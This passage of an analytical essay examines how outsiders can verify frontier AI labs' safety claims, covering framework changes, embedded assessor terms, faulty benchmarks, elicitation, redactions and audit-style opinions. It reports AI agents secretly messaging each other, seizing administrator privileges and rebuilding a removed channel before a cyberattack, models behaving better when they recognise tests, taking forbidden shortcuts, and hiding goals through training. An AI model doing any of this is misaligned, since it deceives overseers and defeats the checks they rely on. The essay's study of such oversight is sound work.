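OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four tracked risk categories, including persuasion. In August 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model as medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories.

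The company said it would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. It didn't say which of these criteria persuasion didn't meet. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

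OpenAI gave a fuller reason in May 2026, arguing that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring a model after release instead of testing it beforehand. This argument has some merit because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and money as well as persuasive text, and a laboratory test can't measure the first three. The harm also tends to build up over many conversations, which leaves some time to respond.

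But less than four months after removing persuasion, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The company can't monitor what people do with it on their own computers, so its main argument against testing before release doesn't hold for that model. Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion and added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion.

The change also affected what a verifier could find. Before April 2025, a verifier checking OpenAI against its own framework would have objected if there were no persuasion results. Afterwards, the same verifier could have found no persuasion tests for the same model and correctly reported that OpenAI had followed its framework.

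### Should auditors choose the tests?

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". They are partly concerned about what they call abstraction errors, in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from examining one component. For example, a clean result on the released model is weak evidence about the safety of a company whose riskiest system is still in internal use. They add that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

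A developer can argue that it knows its models best. Its staff have watched the model through months of training and know which tests have become too easy for it and which tools bring out its abilities. An outsider without this knowledge may waste a short visit on the wrong tests. Open-ended work is also expensive. Answering just the seven agreed questions in the Hugging Face investigation took about $400,000 in computing credits. And if every auditor chooses its own tests, readers can't compare companies. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act have already treated similar facts differently, even though they had a law to guide them.

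There is a good case for consulting the developer, especially on how to run a test, but a weaker one for letting it choose the risks. The engineers who trained a model have no special knowledge of how a bioterrorist would work or how an election campaign misleads voters. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may focus on particular areas as long as audits as a whole cover the field. A fixed core of tests for all developers would keep results comparable, and a verifier could spend the rest of its time on tests it chooses itself.

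OpenAI has moved some way toward this view. In September 2026 it published four areas for outside assessors to examine, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's hope that they will "identify risks we may have missed". Much of the work, however, begins with safety cases, which are the developer's own structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors can challenge the evidence in a safety case, but they also need permission to ask about dangers that no safety case covers.

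### Which remedies have been tried?

Companies and evaluators have tried parts of five remedies, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

An outside body can set the criteria. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a list of risks to assess, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore includes manipulation, which it describes as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" through means such as election interference. The EU's list returned the risk to OpenAI's written policy but didn't produce a test. OpenAI set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". A verifier could confirm that the framework covers manipulation even though it sets no threshold for a test result to cross. To get manipulation tested, an outside body would have to prescribe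 at least a minimum test and keep it up to date.

After OpenAI declined to share its biology thresholds, METR suggested the more modest step of letting developers update their thresholds regularly, as long as they show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any test that uses them.

Managers can also sign a statement that they have listed all relevant tests. Financial auditors already require a letter in which managers confirm that they have handed over all relevant records. No AI developer appears to have signed an equivalent for its evaluations. The closest is a term in Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. Apollo can't publish a fact it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This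 makes individual facts more reliable, but OpenAI doesn't have to confirm that Apollo has seen everything. A useful statement would list every dangerous-capability test on any version of the model since training began, including abandoned tests, though it would still leave out tests that nobody ran.

For those, the verifier needs a right to add tests. Outsiders have added tests when a developer agreed, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of embedded assessors, who will work inside the company. None has an unrestricted right to choose what to test:

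- METR will set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.
- Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Its access covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
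- Transluce can run some of its own evaluations on a handful of models. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It is too early to judge the results because Transluce's six weeks were not due to begin until early December.

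Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company must either follow a recommendation or explain why it didn't. British listed companies have had such a rule for their governance since the 1990s, and their regulator has often complained that the explanations are boilerplate. OpenAI did something similar in the gpt-oss review, within the limits it had set on time and subject. It told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six that asked for additional evaluations. The numbers are small, and preparing a new test takes longer than changing settings. Still, the difference suggests that a developer will more readily improve the tests it has chosen than add others.

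The remaining remedy is to publish a list of what the assessment left out. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Such disclosure is easy and has already had some effect. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Within days, critics were comparing the published terms with his promise.

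An assessor can list only the omissions it knows about, so the developer has to disclose omissions too. OpenAI did this for persuasion when it announced the category's removal and named the measures that would replace testing. A fuller notice would have stated which of the five criteria persuasion failed, included the latest test results, and said what evidence would lead OpenAI to restore the category.

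## What can a sound verification still miss?

A verifier can do its job well and still endorse a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer keeps honest records, tests the right risks and reports 46 solved tasks, and the verifier's re-run gives 47. The close match shows only that the test gives a stable number. The tasks may be faulty, both teams may have used weak tools, the model may act differently in a test than in real use, or the developer may already be using a newer model.

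### A stable score from a faulty test

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming for about 18 months. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report for an open-source Python program. The model writes a fix without seeing the automated tests, and the fix must pass all of them. OpenAI built the set in 2024 after asking three software engineers to review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI's safety policy calls for tracking programming ability, so the scores had some bearing on safety decisions.

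OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Others checked fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

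The 64 attempts hadn't exposed these faults because a faulty test rejects the same correct repair every time. A verifier who re-ran the benchmark would have closely matched the developer's score. The faults make the model look weaker than it is, which is the more worrying kind of error when the ability is dangerous.

Scores on the benchmark could also be too high, because models had evidently seen some of the problems in training. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 percent). This doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise, but re-running the benchmark couldn't have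 ruled it out.

A methodology review can catch such faults if the reviewer reads the problems that models keep failing. If 59.4 percent of those problems are faulty, a reviewer who reads five at random has about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty one. A reviewer who recognizes only half of the faults has an 83 percent chance of noticing one. Finding every fault takes far longer, as OpenAI needed more than 800 individual reviews for its 138 problems.

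Even a careful review can miss faults. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Independent testers have the same problem when they use the same benchmark. Epoch AI ran 484 of the benchmark's problems on its own systems with the same tests, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An outsider who writes new tasks avoids these faults but may introduce others.

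### When both sides underestimate the model

A verifier who uses the developer's test software gets results with the same weaknesses. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, changing only the harness shifted the scores of two OpenAI models by 25 points or more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a similar 2024 finding by METR that elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than model version did.

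Plotting the score against the computing allowed per task is a useful check. In the invented figures below, two models both solve 46 tasks at the developer's limit of eight units.

| Computing per task | Tasks solved by model A | Tasks solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 31 | 43 |
| 2 units | 37 | 45 |
| 4 units | 42 | 46 |
| 8 units | 46 | 46 |

A re-run at eight units would confirm a score of 46 tasks for both models, but it would not show that model A's score is still rising while model B's has leveled off. Model A gained six, then five, then four tasks with successive doublings. If the gains keep shrinking by one, two more doublings would bring it to 51, over the danger line. METR asked OpenAI for plots of this kind of trend when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests.

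Scores that level off as a model gets more computing are encouraging, but they don't prove that testing has found the model's full ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets and repeated chances to resubmit their answers. The extra computing helped little on HealthBench, a medical test. The study suggests that the models may have lacked the knowledge, the automatic grader may have missed the improvement, or the software around the models may not have suited the task. Because it tried only one kind of software, it treats its results as a conservative lower bound. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR also treats its published estimates of the length of task that models can complete as conservative lower bounds.

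A verifier could estimate how much a test is likely to understate a new model's abilities by re-testing the developer's previous model with the latest tools. If the previous model solved 30 tasks at release and now solves 38, a new model's score of 46 is too close to a threshold of 50, because a similar gain would take it past the threshold.

Independent testing usually does no better, because outsiders get so little time and computing power. A specialist who knows the field well may do better. The best arrangement is probably for the specialist to improve the developer's own elicitation.

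### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. If a model behaves better in tests, the results understate how often it misbehaves in real use. METR raised this doubt about Anthropic's alignment evidence.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models were aware of being tested and how that awareness affected their behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), reports a rate of 20.6 percent in experimental models that had gone through reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. This change matters more than the rate because it suggests that some good test results depended on the model knowing it was being tested.

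Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

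Li and colleagues measured what models can recognize when asked, which doesn't show whether they act on it unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that stated they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to investigate a result, but not enough to discard it.

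An OpenAI study from November 2026 found that a test can also make models look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymized records of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

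This may be because some models misidentified the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded in only 22.8 percent. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

Another model seems to have shown the more familiar effect of behaving better when told that it is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from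 57 to 53 percent. The writer did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried the added line in only one environment.

Anthropic found similar evidence in its own investigation of the same underlying model, which it also offers with looser safeguards as Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card, which reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior, and a reader needs that to correct the other results.

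Re-running the developer's tests can't correct for a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real cases and unrecognized tests, but in only 2 percent of the tests it recognizes, and it recognizes 80 percent of tests. The developer will measure 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percent. A verifier who gives the same model the same prompts will also get about 3.6 percent, because the model recognizes the tests just as easily. More re-runs make that figure more precise but no closer to 10. If the next version recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.4 percent although the model is no safer.

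Verifiers can partly address the problem of models recognizing tests. They can measure how recognizable each test is and report that alongside the score, as Li and colleagues recommend. They can also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI's study did. With access to a model's internal states, they could also try altering its internal activity so that it behaves in tests as it does with users. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which this worked, but on a model that the researchers had themselves trained to act differently in tests, which is an easier case.

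A verifier can also refuse to give a conclusion. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Accountants would call this a disclaimer, and it gives readers more information than a favorable score they can't rely on.

A model may also recognize an independent tester's test as a test, even if the developer has never seen it. Independent testers have a further disadvantage, because the records of real use that would make a test more realistic, or show that its results are misleading, belong to the developer.

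### Trouble before the final version exists

Developers often test a model for release after their own staff and systems have used it for weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't caught them. In one case, each of the model's steps looked acceptable, but together they got around a security check. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures.

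Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents in separate hacking tests had been leaving one another messages since May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. On July 4, agents made changes that caused a service outage, and OpenAI learned that they had gained administrator privileges. It revoked the privileges, removed the message board and continued training. Within days the agents had found a way to build another board, and the attack followed.

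The timing supports Apollo Research's argument that a test of the final version couldn't have caught the attack, since it would have come after the damage. Apollo's argument that outsiders with deep access would do better is weaker, because OpenAI's own staff had that access and missed the messages for weeks. Outsiders might have looked in different places, but only if somebody had given them the relevant records and time to read them.

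Apollo Research's second reason for earlier access is that training can remove the evidence. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Such a model escapes detection at the end of training only if two conditions hold: it misbehaves only when it can avoid notice, and testers can't follow its reasoning. One of these conditions may not yet hold earlier in training, so a checkpoint saved then may show a problem that testers would miss in the final version.

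The developer can hide a problem without meaning to. When staff see alarming behavior during training, they may add data to correct it, then continue. Each correction may be reasonable. Repeated often enough, the process can favor a model that has stopped showing the signs over one that has lost the goal. Apollo therefore proposes three kinds of outside check:

- An evaluator tests several checkpoints, either directly or by sending tests for the developer to run.
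- An evaluator inspects the training data and the tasks that rewarded the model.
- The developer records every correction it made, along with what prompted it, and shares the record.

Apollo is "very uncertain" that such problems are easier to see during training, and it admits that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much. It also hopes to carry out these assessments itself. Its approach does have a practical advantage, because checks that run alongside training needn't delay a release. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's November agreement gives Apollo selected checkpoints and the records of interventions in training.

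An independent tester who receives only the finished model misses the same evidence. Outside testers and verifiers both need early access, and inspecting the record of corrections is closer to verification than to testing.

### Conclusions that expire

A conclusion can also be about the wrong model by the time anyone reads it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released, while Anthropic was already using a newer model internally. Test results for one of these three models can support a claim about another only if someone shows that the differences between them don't matter.

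Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports list the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings expire automatically when one of those assumptions fails. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that change often. The UK AI Security Institute suggests repeating tests after similar events, including major model updates, new tools and outside advances in elicitation.

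For the invented developer's score of 46, the conditions might look like this:

| Change after the verifier signs | Why the conclusion may fail | What the verifier repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | The verifier checked a different version | The tests closest to a danger line |
| The developer adds tools or a longer memory | The model may now solve more tasks | The research tasks, with the new features |
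| An outsider publishes a better elicitation method | Four more solved tasks would cross the line | A sample of failed tasks, using the method |
| Staff give the model wider permissions inside the company | The old safeguards may not be enough | The tests of monitoring and access controls |

The conditions are hard to set. If any update voids the conclusion, a developer that updates its models every few weeks will rarely have a valid one, but if only "major" updates count, the developer has a reason to call each update minor. A numerical trigger, such as a score change of three tasks on a short standard test, would leave less room for argument, though a short test can miss changes in other abilities. The verifier also needs prompt notice of every change, and most of the changes in the table are visible only to the developer.

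Independent test results also go out of date, and they often have no expiry conditions. For an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, expiry can only serve as a warning, because the released weights can't be recalled. The verifier therefore has to account for later improvements in tools and further training before it signs off.

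## What can the public conclude when the evidence stays confidential?

The public usually has to decide how far to trust a verifier's conclusion without seeing the transcripts behind it. Suppose a verifier signs a report on the hypothetical developer whose model solved 46 of 100 research tasks, and the developer blacks out a third of the pages. Readers need to know why, and whether the verifier could object.

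### Why companies withhold evidence

Publishing some of the evidence would endanger the public. A transcript in which a model corrects a step in growing a virus would also help readers grow it, and the record of a hacking test may contain a working attack on software that nobody has fixed yet. Published test tasks lose their value because later models may train on them. Details of a company's monitoring software would help an intruder or a misbehaving AI agent get around it.

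Publishing other evidence would mainly harm the company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. Reuters also quoted a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that the information companies guard as intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a risk. For example, the tasks a model is rewarded for during training are valuable to a competitor, but they are also among the best evidence of whether training encouraged the model to cheat.

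Different reasons justify secrecy for different lengths of time. A company can release a hacking transcript once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, and test tasks once the test is retired, but instructions for growing a virus stay dangerous. If the company gives its reason for a redaction, readers can later ask whether that reason still holds.

### What a reader can infer from a standard opinion

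Auditors of company accounts have the same problem. They read contracts, payroll records and customer files that investors never see, then publish a few pages. Those pages are useful because all auditors use nearly the same wording, so anyone who has read a clean opinion will notice the words "except for".

| Opinion | What a reader can infer | What a reader can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor got enough evidence and found no uncorrected material error | That the company is well run, or that the auditor found no errors at all |
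| Qualified | One named part is wrong or lacks evidence, and the rest is fair | That the named part is unimportant |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are misleading | That anyone committed fraud |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge | That the accounts are wrong |

Readers of a clean audit opinion see the final accounts but don't learn what happened before the auditor signed. Auditors ask companies to correct errors first, and companies have a strong reason to comply because US securities regulators generally don't accept a listed company's accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion. Since 2019, the PCAOB has also required auditors of large listed companies to describe their most difficult judgments and how they dealt with them.

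Auditors have to give a reason for a disclaimer, which is hard to interpret without one. In its list of past assessments, Apollo Research records that it "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From that line alone, a reader can't tell whether the problem was the model's behavior in the tests, the time Apollo had, or something else. A problem with the model's behavior would be a reason to worry about the model, while a lack of time would be a reason to ask Anthropic for a longer test.

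Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring it, companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to game it. She concludes that the evidence should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments they can't examine.

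Her objection is strong against a claim like "the risk is very low" but much weaker against "the model solved 46 of these 100 tasks", which a verifier can check without a theory of what makes a model dangerous. Her objection also shows why secrecy does more harm in AI than in accounting. An auditor's private files mostly record routine work under known rules, while a private AI transcript may be what another researcher needs to discover that a test is faulty.

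### A long report for customers and a short one for the public

Customers usually have to promise confidentiality before reading a SOC 2 report. Anyone can read the shorter SOC 3 version, which contains management's assertion, the auditor's opinion and a brief description of the system, but not the auditor's tests or results.

For example, the auditor for the developer's SOC 2 report on its evaluation platform checked 15 tests and found one approval signed two days after release. A customer reading the report learns about the late approval and can ask which model was involved. A reader of the SOC 3 report learns only that the auditor gave a clean opinion on the platform for January to June. That reader can still infer that an accounting firm put its name to the conclusion and that customers have a longer version. A company takes a risk if it publishes a misleading summary while hundreds of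 customers have the details.

Few reports on AI models have a second reader who sees the full version. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings on OpenAI's alignment tests to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's members could notice if the public version misled people. But they are part of OpenAI's governance, whereas the reader of a SOC 2 report is an outsider deciding whether to give the audited company its data.

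### Who approves the text?

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, a tester could publish its research only if the use was noncommercial, the text disclosed no confidential information, and OpenAI had approved it in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The contracts defined confidential information broadly enough to cover their own terms. They also covered any work a tester did with a model version that OpenAI hadn't released by the proposed publication date. Suppose a tester finds an alarming ability in a checkpoint, and OpenAI scraps the checkpoint because of it. The finding stays confidential because the public never got that version. One excerpt ended the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. (OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts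 may have differed.)

Readers of a report published under such terms can infer that the tester endorses what it says. They can't infer anything from the absence of a report, because a tester whose report OpenAI had blocked might also have needed permission to disclose that.

METR's post on gpt-oss went through this kind of review, and METR disclosed in a footnote the one material edit that OpenAI required. While discussing whether OpenAI had set clear criteria for classing a model as High, METR had mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions didn't change.

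Readers know from the footnote that the draft and the paper differed in some way relevant to the criteria, but not whether the draft was stricter, looser or merely worded differently. The cut passage also concerned the only high-urgency recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully carried out, so it was the one readers had most reason to want to see.

In METR's reviews of Anthropic, the outside reviewer checked the company's redactions. METR received the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions for the public version. In the earlier pilot, it had judged the redactions reasonable. A reader who trusts METR can infer that the hidden passages don't undermine Anthropic's argument. METR also promised to update its review if the published report differed from the one it had read in ways that materially affected its opinions. But Anthropic could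 veto publication of the review, so readers couldn't know whether they would have seen a harsher one.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

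Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Readers therefore need to know which terms applied, because a favorable report is weaker evidence if Anthropic could have blocked it. A critical report is informative under either set of terms. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

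### Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI

Apollo Research published the main terms of its four-month pilot inside OpenAI on November 16, 2026. It will write two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behavior. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, each report will also list questions Apollo couldn't assess.

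UA.News reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to cut confidential information from the finished reports, including evidence behind a conclusion. It agreed not to do either merely because the information or finding is unfavorable.

Suppose Apollo finds that a model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 12 of 200 test runs. Under these terms, OpenAI can't remove the finding just because it is embarrassing, but it may be able to argue that the transcripts and test design are confidential. If it succeeded, readers would learn that a model attempted sabotage but would have little basis to judge how realistic the test was. Outsiders can't see why a company asked for a cut, so a rule about motives is hard to enforce. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected both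 its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them is therefore the more useful protection.

When Apollo reports something it learned in staff interviews, readers can give the most weight to facts it has established independently. A fact that OpenAI formally confirmed still depends on the company's word. If OpenAI won't confirm a fact, Apollo can explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Financial auditors follow a stricter rule. Under US standards, they can't give an unqualified opinion if managers refuse to confirm in writing that their records are complete. A refusal by OpenAI could reflect a trade secret rather than bad news, so it is a reason for caution but not proof of a problem.

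| Terms | Who controls the text | What the company can cut | What readers can learn about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI approves it | Anything confidential, including results on unreleased models | What OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI and Apollo, 2026 | Apollo, subject to redactions | Confidential evidence, but no finding simply for being unfavorable | How the cuts affect the conclusions |
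| OpenAI and Transluce, 2026 | Transluce, subject to redactions | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the limits meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Anthropic and METR, early 2026 | METR, with an Anthropic veto on publication | Passages in Anthropic's own report | METR's view of them |

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it isn't allowed to publish those results, even if it finds alarming behavior. Readers therefore can't infer anything about OpenAI's internal models from a favorable Transluce report.

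Companies may also delay the publication of findings. Constantin reported that OpenAI's September principles give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" in its protocols. Software researchers also commonly give companies time to repair a flaw before publishing it. Readers therefore need to know when the testing took place as well as when the report came out, because a report published in March may describe a weakness that existed in November.

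### Is the Apollo agreement a usable first step?

Critics compared the agreement with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI later fired, had been its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote on X, as Boise State Public Radio reported, that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access instead of "being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, objected that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

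The limits on talking to staff matter most for what the public can conclude. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who knows about a discarded test run may not want to mention it with the company listening. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

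Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. But in September it had argued that meaningful testing needs employee-level access, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreement because OpenAI had signed it voluntarily and the partners were credible, but he thought it clearly fell short of Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

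Reviewers with full access would still need to state the scope of their review carefully. Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-level access in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the company's documents and that something would go unreviewed.

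The Apollo terms on publication are a clear improvement over the 2025 excerpts, because Apollo can report bad news and explain what it couldn't see. If Apollo reports a serious problem, readers can take it seriously despite the limits on its access. A report of no problem is less reliable, so readers should first check what Apollo was unable to examine.

### A model opinion

A hypothetical developer claims, "In five runs of our 100 research tasks, the released model solved 46 on average, below our danger line of 50." A verifier might publish the following opinion.

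1. Scope: We checked this claim for the model released on March 1. We did not judge whether the tasks or the danger line are a good measure of the risk.
2. Access: We read and re-scored every transcript from three runs, which gave 44, 46 and 48. The company has no transcripts for the other two. It chose the four employees we interviewed.
3. Reliance on the company: The company signed a statement that it made no other runs, which we couldn't confirm independently. It declined to attest to one employee's statement about the two runs without transcripts.
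4. Redactions: The company removed the wording of the tasks and a paragraph on training methods from this report. It removed no scores or findings. We read the full text, and the cuts don't affect our conclusion.
5. Conclusion: Except for the possible effect of the two runs without transcripts, the claim is fairly stated in all material respects. We give reasonable assurance.
6. Expiry: This opinion ends on August 31, or earlier if the company trains the model further or gives it new tools.

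Readers can learn from the scope line which model and which claim the verifier checked, and that nobody has vouched for the test itself. They can't judge the test either, because the company has cut the wording of the tasks, so it remains unclear whether 100 such tasks measure the danger.

A reader can use the access line to work out how much the missing transcripts matter. The three recorded runs solved 138 tasks in total. Five runs averaging 50 would total 250, so the other two would have had to average 56. The best recorded run solved only 48, so an average of 56 is unlikely to have happened by chance, but staff could have reached it with stronger tools or more computing. The transcripts would have shown which settings they used.

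The line on reliance is a reason to take that possibility seriously. An employee told the verifier something about the same two runs, and the company declined to confirm it. The statement might have been harmless, wrong, or about a confidential tool. A careful reader would ask the company to repeat the two runs, which would take little effort.

Readers who trust the verifier can infer from the redaction line that the cuts haven't removed a score or softened a finding. That assurance would be weaker if the company had also had the right to approve the opinion.

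The words "except for" in the conclusion mean that the verifier found the rest of the claim fair. A journalist would be wrong to shorten this to "outside experts confirmed that the model is below the danger line", because the verifier left out two of the five runs and didn't assess the danger line.

Readers will know when August 31 has passed, but they can't see whether the company has trained the model further since March. The verifier should therefore keep a public page that shows whether the opinion still stands.

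## Can a verifier stay independent of the company it checks?

Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the verifier, so it matters whether the verifier is free to disagree with the company it checks. Most verifiers depend on that company for fees, and nearly all depend on it for access. The best measurement of how much this dependence distorts reports comes from factory audits in western India.

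### The Gujarat experiment

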